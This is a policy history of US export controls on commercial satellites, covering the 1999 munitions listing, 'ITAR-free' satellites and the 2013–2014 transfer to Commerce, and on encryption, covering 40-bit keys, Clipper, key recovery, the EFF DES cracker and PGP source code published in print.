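The end date of the comparison matters as much as the measure used. Using the trade association's revenue figures, Hoffner found that the US share was already returning to its earlier level by 2009. In 2013 it reached 69%, higher than before the controls changed, although satellites were still on the munitions list. A few expensive satellites can distort one year's figure, and the share might have been higher still if Commerce had controlled satellite exports. But the recovery is hard to reconcile with the view that the controls had permanently damaged American manufacturers. BIS's 2014 study omitted the recovery and repeated the old comparison between the late 1990s and 2002–2005.

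### The "ITAR-free" satellite

The best-known argument against the controls was that they encouraged foreign companies to stop buying American parts. Its main example was a French satellite that China could launch.

Suppose a French manufacturer used an American pressure regulator in a satellite's propulsion system. Under the see-through rule, sending the finished satellite to a Chinese launch site meant re-exporting a US defence article to China, which the U.S. State Department's policy was to refuse. One ITAR-controlled part was enough, as the department's *Blue Lantern Post-Shipment End Use Check on Satellite Components* (2008) confirms, so a satellite containing one could neither be sold to China nor launched there for another country's operator.

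The manufacturer could give up the Chinese launch or avoid US-controlled parts. Alcatel Space, a French company that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, chose the second option and began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. Avoiding these parts added about 6% to the cost of one satellite, Chinasat 6B, according to the trade blog Learn Export Compliance. Customers could save much more on the launch. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes a Chinese launch bid estimated at up to 40% below those of Western competitors.

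China launched at least four of these satellites:

- Apstar 6 in April 2005
- Chinasat 6B in July 2007
- Chinasat 9 in 2008
- W3C, for the French operator Eutelsat, in October 2011, as reported by Connectivity Business News

A satellite with the label could still contain American parts. Thales Alenia relied on its US suppliers to certify which agency controlled each component, and some suppliers classed their parts as commercial or dual-use. The State Department became suspicious and searched its records in May 2008. It found 56 licences and agreements that mentioned Spacebus, the satellite model, some of them covering thousands of controlled parts. None of the licences it listed named the exact version that Thales Alenia had built for China, so the search did not establish whether the Chinese satellites contained controlled parts. The department asked its embassy in Paris to obtain parts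 lists for the three satellites built for Chinese operators.

For years Thales Alenia maintained that State was adding ordinary components to the munitions list to stop sales to China. It dropped that position in August 2013. In a statement published by SpaceNews, it said that several US manufacturers had been misclassifying munitions-list hardware since about 2000. State had concluded that any violations were the suppliers' fault, not Thales Alenia's. The company had already abandoned the product line. State fined one supplier, Aeroflex, $8 million, according to Sky Brokers' *ChinaSat-6B (ZX-6B) at 116° East*, a vendor's web page.

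So the most famous example of a company designing out American parts was partly a case of American companies mislabelling them. It also shows that the control was hard to enforce, because the State Department took years to establish that the parts were there. After that, Thales Alenia could not easily continue without them.

These satellites can explain very little of the fall in the US market share. Thales Alenia was the only Western manufacturer with such a product line in 2007, according to *China Launches New Communications Satellite*, a Space.com report. The first one was launched in April 2005, but the US revenue share for 2002–2005 as a whole was already down to 41%. In any case, American manufacturers could not have launched their satellites in China without a presidential waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions.

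The effect on components may have been larger, though the evidence comes mostly from American suppliers. More than a third of the companies in the 2007 survey said "ITAR-free" products had affected them. Some said the European Space Agency had told European companies to find non-American sources and had paid to develop alternatives. The Air Force Research Laboratory cites a star tracker (a sensor that works out a spacecraft's orientation from the stars) that its maker redesigned with French components after the space agency had studied the effects of the ITAR for a year. In the 2014 survey, respondents mentioned "ITAR-free" products 71 times.

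### Other explanations for the decline

Much of the fall in market share came too early for the 1999 change to explain it. The US revenue share dropped by 11 points between 1996–1998 and 1999–2001, about half of the total decline. Since satellites often take three years or more to build and launch, customers had ordered many of the satellites launched in 1999–2001 before Congress put satellites on the munitions list. Licensing delays could have postponed some launches, but lost orders would mostly have reduced the US share later.

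The earlier period is not a clean baseline either. Customers ordered many of the satellites launched in 1996–1998 while State still controlled at least some of them as munitions, so the usual before-and-after comparison is not between a period without munitions controls and one with them. Hoffner overstates this by treating all commercial satellites before 1996 as munitions, since State had transferred some to Commerce in 1992.

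The telecommunications downturn also hurt American manufacturers. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled its planned network. World revenue from making satellites averaged slightly over $10 billion a year in all three periods, but American companies lost more when orders for the phone networks ended because they had supplied most of those satellites. The geostationary figures largely remove this effect and still show a 10-point fall, so the loss of those orders cannot be the whole explanation.

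European governments were also investing directly in their commercial satellite manufacturers, while the US government supported its own indirectly through military and civil contracts. European companies introduced three new satellite platforms in the five years before the 2007 study, and American companies had introduced none since 1999. The Air Force laboratory acknowledged the role of government investment but did not try to separate its effect from that of export controls. The two are hard to separate because Europe was funding some of its components specifically to avoid the ITAR.

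The 2007 study did not adjust for exchange rates, which can affect market share. A weak euro makes European satellites cheaper for foreign buyers, while a strong one raises the dollar value of European sales. Orders for one large network or a few expensive satellites can also shift a year's totals, and averaging over several years only partly corrects for this.

For comparison, American rocket companies' share of the international commercial launch market fell from 40% in 1996–2000 to 20% in 2002–2006. The Air Force laboratory blamed mainly price competition and the end of the phone-network launches. The 1999 change does not explain the decline, because the State Department had controlled rocket exports throughout.

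The companies' own loss estimates support the same conclusion. Average US revenue from making satellites fell by $2.4 billion a year, from $6.6 billion in 1996–1998 to $4.2 billion in 2002–2006. The $588 million in annual lost sales covers the whole space industry, and even if all of it had been satellites, it would account for only about a quarter of that drop. Contracts that companies never pursued could raise the proportion, but nobody has estimated their value.

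*Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008), a separate study for the Defense Department, covered satellites, semiconductors, machine tools and advanced materials. It found no compelling case that export controls explained the loss of US market share in satellites. Van Atta and colleagues thought improving foreign competitors and the industry's normal cycles explained it better. Apart from a few important cases, companies could point to only a handful of sales lost to foreign rivals because of licensing.

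Van Atta and colleagues did not dismiss the industry's complaints, because the long licensing delays were recent and their effects might not yet have appeared in the market data. By the time they did, it might be too late to reverse them. Because several countries now made advanced communications satellites, they recommended using specific technical criteria to decide which satellites belonged under the ITAR. Their case for reform therefore did not depend on showing that the controls had already caused the decline.

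### Whether the controls slowed China

The surveys collected information from American companies about costs, so they provide almost no evidence about security benefits. Measuring those benefits would require estimating how Chinese rockets and satellites would have developed with access to American parts and customers.

The available evidence suggests the controls did little to hold back Chinese rockets. China's long run of successful launches began in 1996 and continued after the 1999 change. The space journalist Peter de Selding, in *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant*, judged that the controls had "failed completely" to slow China's rocket development, because the Chinese government and companies needed so many launches themselves. But he thought the controls had stunted the growth of China's launch sales to other countries. Aviation Week's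 *Indonesian Order Underscores Resurgence of China's Long March* described China in 2007 as only "inching back" into the commercial launch market.

Supporters of the controls saw this as a benefit. Foreign customers would have brought China's rocket industry money and more of the contact with Western engineers and insurers that had led to the violations of the 1990s. But sanctions on China already kept complete American satellites off Chinese rockets, so the munitions listing added only a barrier to European satellites with American parts. Thales Alenia's sales show that this barrier did not fully work for several years.

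The controls did not stop other countries from learning to build good satellites. The CSIS group found that in 1998 European and Asian manufacturers made satellites that were smaller, less powerful and shorter-lived than American ones, but that they had caught up within a decade. Chao said the controls might have slowed foreign space programmes or made them more expensive. He also thought the controls might have pushed some countries to develop technology they would otherwise have bought from the United States.

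Defenders of the controls in Congress cared most about keeping American technology away from China. Hoffner credits Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, with helping to ensure that any reform preserved the embargo. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official who oversaw the later changes, recalled that Congress had made this a legal condition.

That concern did not require applying the same licensing system to allies, which bought 73% of the space exports reported in the 2007 survey. The State Department eventually approved nearly all of those sales, so the controls mostly delayed them rather than blocking them. In 2020, Hoffner was still recommending that the government study how much the rules had slowed China's progress.

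## How satellites were returned to Commerce control

Satellites went onto the munitions list on March 15, 1999, and ordinary commercial communications satellites stayed on it for fifteen years and eight months, until November 10, 2014. Almost nine-tenths of that time passed before Congress let the President decide again which list satellites belonged on. State and Commerce then took 22 months to write the new rules and bring them into force.

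| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| March 15, 1999 | All satellites go onto the munitions list by law | |
| June 10, 2009 | The House votes to let the President move them, but the Senate does not act | 10 years 3 months |
| October 28, 2009 | The NDAA for fiscal 2010 orders a risk assessment | 4½ months |
| April 18, 2012 | Defense and State deliver the final assessment | 2 years 6 months |
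| January 2, 2013 | The NDAA for fiscal 2013 returns the choice to the President | 8½ months |
| May 24, 2013 | State and Commerce propose rules | Nearly 5 months |
| May 13, 2014 | They issue interim final rules | Nearly 12 months |
| November 10, 2014 | The main changes take effect | 6 months |

### The bills that failed

Congress first tried to speed up the new system in November 1999, when it provided for quicker licensing of satellite exports to allies in urgent cases, such as a fault in orbit or a bid deadline. The provision, which appears in the notes to Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), left satellites on the munitions list.

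In May 2008 the House passed a broader export control bill sponsored by Howard Berman, a California Democrat. It would have ordered a review of the whole system and set time limits for licensing, but the Senate sent it to committee and took no further action, according to the National Academies.

On June 10, 2009, the House passed a foreign relations bill that addressed satellites directly. Section 826 would have let the President remove satellites and their parts from the munitions list, except for exports to China. The Obama administration supported it, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Satellite Export Control Legislation*. This bill also stalled in the Senate.

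House members were pursuing a second route, as Government Executive's *House targets satellite export controls* (2009) described. On June 25 the House passed a defence bill requiring Defense and State to report on how taking satellite components off the list would affect security. The requirement remained after negotiations with the Senate and became section 1248 of the NDAA for fiscal 2010. It changed no controls but forced the Pentagon to take a position.

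### The Section 1248 report

The assessment was due in April 2010, according to *Prospects and concerns for export control reform* (Foust, 2010). The Departments of Defense and State sent Congress an interim version in May 2011 and the final one, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), in April 2012, two years late. The final version is usually called the Section 1248 report.

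The reviewers used the method that the administration was already applying to the rest of the munitions list, and did not try to quantify the risk. Specialists from Defense, State, Commerce, NASA and the intelligence agencies first decided which kinds of spacecraft were mainly military. They then asked how much military or intelligence advantage each item gave, and whether countries outside the United States and its partners could supply it. Finally, they described the items that should stay on the list by measurable features, such as the width of a telescope, and anything that did not fit a description would move to Commerce.

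The departments concluded that communications satellites without classified components and imaging satellites below set performance limits no longer belonged on the munitions list, and that most of their parts could come off it too. Other countries sold equivalents, and the United States was the only spacefaring nation that treated all commercial satellites as munitions. The departments judged that keeping common satellites on the list brought "no noticeable benefit to national security".

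Licensing records supported this view for allies. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and another 4% with conditions. The remaining 0.3%, or about six, were denied or sent back for lack of information.

The departments warned that a country with little experience in space could use the satellites for basic military communications, imaging or jamming. Without suitable Commerce controls, they said, the transfer "could significantly improve the military potential of another country". Their case for moving the satellites therefore depended on Commerce keeping a licence requirement and refusing sales to embargoed countries.

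The departments worried more about expertise than hardware because they thought foreign engineers would learn more from American specialists during launch preparations or a failure investigation than by taking a satellite apart. The 1998 law's safeguards fit this risk poorly. The law required guards for an empty satellite stand in Russia, as Bigelow had complained, but it did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

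An appendix gives a more concrete example of a security benefit than any in the industry surveys. China had recently tried to buy a complete set of working European imaging satellites, but US re-export rules blocked the sale because the satellites contained American technology. The departments proposed keeping that technology on the munitions list.

They argued that controls stricter than those of other countries achieved nothing when foreign equivalents existed, yet they recommended stricter controls for China. These positions are consistent only if some American parts were hard to replace. The blocked sale suggests that some were, as does Thales Alenia's decision to give up its "ITAR-free" satellites.

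### Why Congress agreed in 2012

David Fite, a senior aide on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a conference in March 2010 that Congress had long lacked clear evidence against the controls, because the industry's lost sales could always be blamed on something else, such as a general downturn. Speaking for himself, he said that members changed their minds when a major European manufacturer began selling "ITAR-free" satellites, which gave them a simple example of a control driving customers away from American suppliers.

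The bar on China was also essential. Fite said he had "no doubt that this provision would not have passed the House" without it. But the 2009 bill did not get through the Senate, even though it had a China bar and the President's support, and "ITAR-free" satellites were already on sale.

By 2012, supporters had gained a formal finding from the Pentagon and had attached the measure to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year.

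The Pentagon's finding mattered because critics had accused earlier administrations of putting trade before security. Bill Reinsch, president of the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, warned in 2010 that "You can't win an export control reform fight talking about jobs and exports". The Defense Department could make other arguments. Gary Payton, a senior Air Force official, argued in 2010 that the controls hurt the department's own suppliers. Gregory Schulte, the Pentagon's space policy chief, argued when he presented the report that they took up staff time needed for more sensitive technology, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Plan for Space Exports*.

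Berman had introduced a separate satellite bill in November 2011, according to the Satellite Industry Association's *News & Resources*. It attracted 19 co-sponsors. In 2012 he and Adam Smith, another Democrat, worked with two Republican committee chairs, Buck McKeon of Armed Services and Ileana Ros-Lehtinen of Foreign Affairs, to put the reform into the House defence bill. The measure therefore had senior sponsors in both parties. A companion Senate bill never left committee, but the Senate approved the final defence bill by 81 votes to 14, according to Voteview's *112th Congress > Senate > Vote 464*.

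### What section 1261 changed and what it kept

President Barack Obama signed the act on January 2, 2013. Section 1261 ended the requirement to keep every satellite on the munitions list, but it did not move any satellite itself. Before removing one, the President had to determine that removal was in the interests of national security. He also had to send Congress a report explaining any differences between the final rules and the drafts it had already received with the Section 1248 report. SpaceNews reported that negotiators had eased some of the reporting requirements in the final text.

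Section 1261 also bars exports of the transferred satellites and parts to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, directly or through another country. It prohibits launching the satellites from those countries or on their rockets. The President can waive the bar if he finds that doing so is in the national interest and notifies Congress.

This added to the existing restrictions. The Tiananmen sanctions covered munitions and Chinese launches of American satellites. Once a part was no longer a munition, those sanctions would not have stopped a European company from selling China a satellite that contained it. Nor would they have stopped an American owner from selling China a satellite already in orbit. Defense and State had pointed out these gaps in 2012 and recommended closing them.

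The bar shaped the later rules. One commenter asked BIS to let foreign satellites with up to 25% American content go to China without a licence, as the ordinary *de minimis* rule would allow. BIS refused, saying section 1261 required a zero threshold. Another complained that civilian satellite parts would face a stricter policy for China than former military items in the 600 series. BIS replied in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) that the law required denial.

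European manufacturers could now use American parts in satellites for most of the world without seeking US approval for each resale. But a satellite with even one specially designed American connector still could not be sold to China or launched there. After the rollback, manufacturers therefore had reason to avoid American parts only in satellites for the Chinese market, for which Thales Alenia had designed its "ITAR-free" satellites.

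### A line drawn by capability

The old munitions category covered almost anything designed or modified for a spacecraft, so a solar array for a television satellite faced nearly the same controls as a military imaging satellite. The State Department replaced that broad definition with a list of specific capabilities in the *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014).

The new munitions list covered satellites that could attack other satellites, detect nuclear explosions, intercept signals, or track moving objects in real time. It also covered those that broadcast navigation signals or contained classified equipment. State set numerical limits for imaging satellites. An optical satellite with fewer than 40 spectral bands stayed on the list if its telescope's aperture, the opening that collects light, was wider than 0.35 metres. Radar satellites stayed on the list unless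 they operated between 1 and 10 gigahertz with a bandwidth below 300 megahertz. Bandwidth determines how finely a radar can measure distance, which is to about half a metre at 300 megahertz.

State rejected requests to treat a commercial buyer as enough reason to release a satellite. It also kept control of launch vehicles and most crewed spacecraft. A rocket that carries tourists uses much of the same technology as one that carries a warhead, and BIS said it could not yet separate the two.

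Commerce created four entries for the items it received. ECCN 9A515 covers spacecraft, ground equipment and parts, while 9B515, 9D515 and 9E515 cover test equipment, software and technology. Commerce kept a catch-all for parts "specially designed" for a listed spacecraft, so that nothing removed from the munitions list would escape control by accident. BIS had first proposed to control "space-qualified" parts, but companies objected that an ordinary component might become controlled just by passing a test for use in space, so BIS changed the wording.

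Commerce also departed from the see-through rule. A satellite under 9A515 stays under Commerce's control even if it contains a munitions-list part, unless the part gives it one of the capabilities on State's list. Universities got a licence exception for research satellites, modelled on an existing ITAR exemption.

### Two satellites for a British operator

Before the change, an American company needed a munitions licence to sell an ordinary communications satellite to a British operator that planned to launch it from French Guiana on a European rocket.

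From November 2014 the satellite fell under 9A515. This entry required a licence for every country except Canada, but the company could use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, which covers 36 close partners. For a satellite, BIS looks at both the country that launches it and the country that will control it afterwards. France and Britain were both among these partners, so the company could ship without an individual licence if it met the exception's conditions, which include a written undertaking from the buyer. A later transfer from the operator to a company in Brazil would need a licence.

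American engineers would still need State's permission to help fit the satellite to the rocket or to help investigate a failed launch, because State controls such help as a "defense service" whichever department controls the satellite. After the transfer to Commerce, State therefore still controlled the kind of help that had caused the Hughes and Loral scandals. If the operator chose a launch site outside the NATO countries and other major US allies, the manufacturer would also need a licence and have to meet the special launch controls of 1998, which Congress had left in place.

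Suppose the same operator orders an imaging satellite with a 0.6-metre telescope. The smallest angle a telescope can resolve is about 1.22 times the wavelength of light divided by the aperture. From 500 kilometres up, in green light, a 0.35-metre telescope can at best separate objects about one metre apart, and a 0.6-metre telescope objects a little under 0.6 metres apart. The larger telescope exceeds State's limit, so the satellite remains a munition. The company needs a munitions licence even though the buyer is British and plans to sell the pictures to farmers. The operator also cannot resell the satellite without State's approval.

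A capability limit is easier to apply than a judgement about a designer's intent, but it can go out of date. Companies told State in 2013 that the 0.35-metre limit was already too low for the world market. State kept the limit and promised to review it within six months of publishing the rule.

### Radiation-hardened chips

Some chips moved to Commerce control earlier, on June 27, 2014, because ordinary electronics were approaching the munitions list's thresholds. Radiation in orbit or from a nuclear explosion can corrupt data and destroy circuits, so the list covered chips that met five tests of radiation resistance. These included surviving a total dose of 500,000 rads and a burst of 500 million rads per second.

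These five limits had been set for specialised military and space chips. By 2013 manufacturers feared that their next purely commercial products would unintentionally meet all five. The companies would then have to register with the State Department as munitions makers and obtain licences for their own development work. Six commenters asked for an immediate transfer, and the departments agreed to the shortest delay the law allowed, 45 days.

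Commerce kept five similar tests in paragraph 9A515.d but added the condition that the chip be specially designed for a defence article, a 600 series item or a spacecraft covered by 9A515. A commercial chip that happens to resist radiation therefore falls outside the entry, though another entry may cover it. Paragraph 9A515.e covers less resistant space chips, which survive between 100,000 and 500,000 rads and withstand hits from single heavy particles. BIS required licences to export these chips to fewer destinations because it considered them less of a security concern.

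### Revisions since 2014

The departments completed their review of the imaging limit in January 2017, more than two years late. State raised the aperture limit from 0.35 to 0.50 metres, so a satellite with a 0.4-metre telescope moved to Commerce while the 0.6-metre one in the example stayed with State. The satellites that moved did not get the full benefit of the Commerce system, because exporters needed BIS's agreement before using Strategic Trade Authorization for them. The departments also moved NASA's James Webb Space Telescope to the Commerce list. Its mirror is far wider than the limit, but it points away from Earth.

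In 2024 Commerce eased controls on exports to close allies for items it already regulated. In April it ended most licence requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom as part of the AUKUS defence partnership. The communications satellite in the example no longer needs a licence on national security grounds for export to Britain. In October BIS extended this treatment to some imaging and servicing spacecraft that it had left out in April, and it eased controls on less sensitive parts for more than 40 countries. At the same time, State proposed moving more space items to Commerce control.

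The executive branch made all these changes by rule, which section 1513 had prevented it from doing for 14 years. A space policy issued since the autumn of 2025 directs State and Commerce to update their space export policies "as appropriate" within 120 days and every two years after that, as quoted in CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*. That wording lets the departments decide how much to change.

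### Effects on licensing and sales

In its 2014 rule, the State Department estimated that the change would alter exports by less than $100 million a year, far below the annual losses that companies had reported in the 2007 survey. The survey covered more technology than the rule moved, and State's low estimate also kept the rule from counting as "major", which would have brought further requirements. Still, the estimate suggests that officials did not expect the industry to recover everything it said it had lost.

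Some export lawyers had also expected little change. John Ordway said in 2010 that State by then usually decided applications within about 60 days, so a move to Commerce might not be "a really huge deal". He thought the main difference would be that Commerce's licensing office was more willing to help companies. He probably underestimated the benefit for parts suppliers, because the *de minimis* rule and the exception for 36 partner countries removed the need for many licence applications.

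Market share is a poor test of the reform. The US share of satellite manufacturing revenue had already recovered before the rules changed, so a high share afterwards would not show that the reform worked. Since 2019, SpaceX has also launched thousands of Starlink satellites that it builds for its own network. These greatly increase the number of American-made satellites in orbit, but they are not sales to foreign customers. A better test would compare foreign orders for American satellites and parts before and after 2014, separating the items that moved to Commerce from those that stayed with State.

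## How the encryption controls worked and why they stopped holding

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption as a munition. Congress later put satellites on the munitions list by name, but it had not done so with encryption, so the executive branch could loosen the encryption controls by issuing new rules. It did so several times in the 1990s, though critics complained that each change lagged behind the market.

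### Why encryption was a munition

For decades after the Second World War, governments and armed forces bought nearly all encryption equipment. For that reason, even opponents of the later controls, such as Diffie and Landau (2000) in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, thought the original listing made sense. Once banks and other businesses needed encryption too, officials could not tell civilian products from military ones by their design, because a system good enough for a billion-dollar transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. They classified products by the strength of their encryption instead.

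The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised the State Department on encryption licences. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government examine new products and influence their design, since any company that wanted to export had to submit its product for review. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually reduce what they could intercept, but wanted to put that off.

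Even weak encryption could hinder the NSA's interception of messages if enough people used it. As Diffie and Landau explain, interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. Encryption itself marks a message as interesting when few messages are encrypted, but when many are, the equipment cannot sort them and they fill the interceptor's disks.

Munitions licensing was poorly suited to ordinary software. Approval could take weeks or months. The exporter also had to name the final customer, but companies that sold through distributors often did not know who that was. The State Department could refuse a licence even when foreign companies sold an equivalent product.

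### Key length and brute-force search

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys until the message becomes readable, which is called a brute-force search. The table gives the time needed to try every key at 88.8 billion keys a second, the average speed of a machine built in 1998. Finding the right key takes half that time on average.

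| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | 9.4 days |
| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 120 billion billion years |

Computers were much slower when the government chose its first limit. A personal computer in 1992 needed about a month to break a 40-bit key. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to break, so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years.

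The 56-bit length came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data. IBM's original cipher had a 128-bit key, which the company reportedly shortened after discussions with the NSA (Grimmett 2001, *Encryption Export Controls*). Critics suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could break. DES still became the most widely used commercial cipher, and by the end of 1997 nearly half of the known encryption products worldwide offered it.

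### The 40-bit arrangement

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. The deal let mass-market programs move quickly to the Commerce list if they used RSA's RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key.

According to the National Research Council, a product qualified for transfer only if users could not alter its encryption and its method for exchanging keys met separate limits. To check a product, State sent the company test data and a random key. The company encrypted the data and returned the result, which had to match the correct answer. State published these requirements in a newsletter instead of the *Federal Register*, so it could change them without public comment. The transfer usually covered only object code. Source code, which programmers can easily modify, generally stayed on the munitions list.

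Encryption designed only for banking or money transactions was exempt from the munitions list at any strength, and State generally licensed strong encryption for American companies' foreign subsidiaries to use internally. The 40-bit limit therefore mainly affected general-purpose software for other customers.

Neither side can have liked the compromise. Product plans and personnel files needed more than a month's protection, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that by January 1997 someone had broken a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours. The NSA, meanwhile, would have struggled to sort the world's messages if even a few per cent of them had used 40-bit keys.

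### Clipper and key recovery

The Clinton administration looked for a way to allow strong encryption without losing access to messages. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt voice calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold part of a spare key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the parts to listen to a call.

The government adopted Clipper for its own sensitive but unclassified calls in 1994 and hoped that industry would follow, but few buyers did. Companies objected to government agencies holding the keys, and they doubted that foreign customers would buy a product the US government could unlock. In July 1994 the administration agreed to consider private "trusted third parties" as key holders. By 1996 it had also renamed "key escrow" to "key recovery", a design in which a third party holds a key that lets the government decrypt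 a user's data.

Businesses had reason to want spare keys for stored files, because employees lose passwords or leave. They had much less reason to want them for live communications, since someone who loses the key to a phone call can call again. Police and intelligence agencies wanted access to both.

Criminals could also choose products without key recovery. Officials conceded this, but they expected products with key recovery to become common enough to displace the others, and they expected many criminals to use whatever came with their computers.

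### The National Research Council's advice

Congress had asked the National Research Council for an independent study, which appeared in May 1996. Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired the committee, and many of its members had served in government. Opponents of the controls expected the study to support the administration.

The committee concluded that the advantages of wider encryption use outweighed the disadvantages. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances, and they reported that the classified details were not essential to the policy debate, although officials had often said that outsiders could not judge the issue without secret information.

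The National Research Council accepted that export controls had slowed the spread of encryption. It argued that the controls could hold back products but not knowledge, so widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run. The controls also reduced the supply of strong encryption to Americans. The council did not recommend ending them. It wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit DES products easily and the government to raise that limit as technology advanced, Tech Monitor reported. It also advised against promoting key escrow aggressively before anyone had tested it on a large scale.

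### The transfer of November 1996

On November 15, 1996, President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce list and set the conditions for the move in Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996). Encryption designed for military use stayed under the State Department's control. A White House (1996) memorandum cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the market's value to the US economy.

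The Commerce Department's rule, published in the Federal Register (1996) on December 30, treated products differently according to their strength and design:

- Products with key recovery could have keys of any length. After a one-time review, companies could export them without individual licences to all but seven countries, including Iran and North Korea.
- Products with 56-bit keys and no key recovery could go out until the end of 1998, but only if the company submitted a satisfactory plan to build or sell recoverable products. It had to renew this permission every six months by meeting the milestones in its plan.
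- Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review and then for release from the special encryption controls.
- Most other encryption needed a licence for every country except Canada.

The transfer removed few controls. The executive order kept several features of the munitions system and set aside the dual-use law's provisions on foreign availability. Clinton stated that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that courts could not review the question without exposing classified information. Commerce could consider foreign products but did not have to approve a licence because of them. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote on licences for the first time. Diffie and Landau note that licensing staff moved from State to Commerce with the work, which made the change look more like one of form than of substance.

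The administration had adopted the National Research Council's 56-bit figure but made it conditional on key recovery, which the council's committee had advised it not to push. More than 60 companies submitted plans, according to testimony in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, The Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002). But in 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley, while defending the policy's aims, called its implementation a failure. That September, before the two years were up, the administration announced it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products.

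### The machine that broke DES

By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, had built a machine to find DES keys and shown how little protection their 56 bits gave. The EFF built it because officials kept telling Congress that such searches were impractical. In June 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh had asked William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to break one message. Crowell answered that a 64-bit key would take 7,000 years. In 1998 a Justice Department official told senators that breaking a single 56-bit message had taken 14,000 computers more than four months, and that the FBI had no such resources.

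EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) describes an ordinary personal computer controlling about 1,500 custom chips, which together held some 37,000 search units. Each unit tested 2.5 million keys a second. The chips rejected nearly all the wrong keys, and the computer checked the few that remained. Because the units work independently, doubling the number of chips doubles the search speed.

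The machine's budget was about $210,000, with $130,000 spent on materials and the rest on design and testing. Fewer than ten people worked on it, none of them full-time, and volunteers wrote the software. It began searching for the key in a public contest on July 13, 1998, and found it 56 hours later, after trying 24.8% of the possible keys. That was somewhat lucky, since an average search at that speed would take 4.7 days. The previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

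The officials' estimates may have been right for general-purpose computers, but not for machines built specifically to break encryption. The cryptographer Michael Wiener had published plans for a million-dollar DES-breaking machine in 1993. At the speed of EFF's machine, trying every 64-bit key would take between six and seven years instead of 7,000.

The machine did not resolve the NSA's concern about volume, because at 4.7 days a key it could break fewer than 80 keys a year. It showed that a police force or a foreign government could read a few important messages, but not that anyone could scan millions of encrypted ones. The risk to a few important messages was still enough to matter to companies choosing a product. Customers around the world had come to want 128-bit keys, which cost no more to use.

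It is unclear how far the machine influenced policy. The administration freed exports of 56-bit encryption two months after the contest, but William Reinsch, who then ran export controls at Commerce, credited the change to more than a year of talks with industry, police and privacy groups.

### Counting foreign products

American companies also argued that the controls only sent customers to foreign suppliers. The best-known evidence was a June 1999 study from George Washington University, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). It counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a December 1997 survey had found. Britain made 139 of the products and Germany 104. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES.

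The researchers updated an existing database by searching the web, reading trade publications and asking specialist mailing lists for information. They judged foreign products to be, on average, comparable in quality to American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobbying group, helped pay for the study, and two of its five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. Readers can check the count against the published list of products, but it does not measure sales or use, since every product counted equally.

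An earlier study by Commerce and the NSA, published in January 1996, found that American software still dominated world markets. Grimmett reports that, according to the study, export controls had reduced the US share of the market for specialised security software in 14 countries but had made little or no difference in seven others. Buyers had no good way to judge a product's real strength, so the controls could lose American companies sales to foreign products labelled "DES" even if those products were less secure than advertised. But weak foreign encryption did less damage to American intelligence, so a count of foreign products is better evidence that the controls hurt American business than that they had stopped working.

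Some foreign companies did benefit from the controls. Brokat, a German firm, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American web browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market, according to a Commerce Department advisory group, and had expanded into other software for electronic commerce. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, advertised "Strong crypto. Long keys. No export restrictions."

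### Source code on paper and online

The controls worked best on finished products from identifiable companies and poorly on software that anyone could copy. In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He made it freely available in the United States, and someone reportedly sent it abroad over the internet. Prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann for a possible breach of the export rules.

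While the investigation was under way, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. A foreign reader could scan the pages, correct the errors and compile a working program. The government did not try to stop publication. Prosecutors later closed the case without charges or an explanation, and Diffie and Landau suggest that the book was the reason. Officials maintained that they could control source code in electronic form, but they avoided claiming the same power over print, which the First Amendment protects. Several programmers were meanwhile in court challenging the government's claim over electronic source code.

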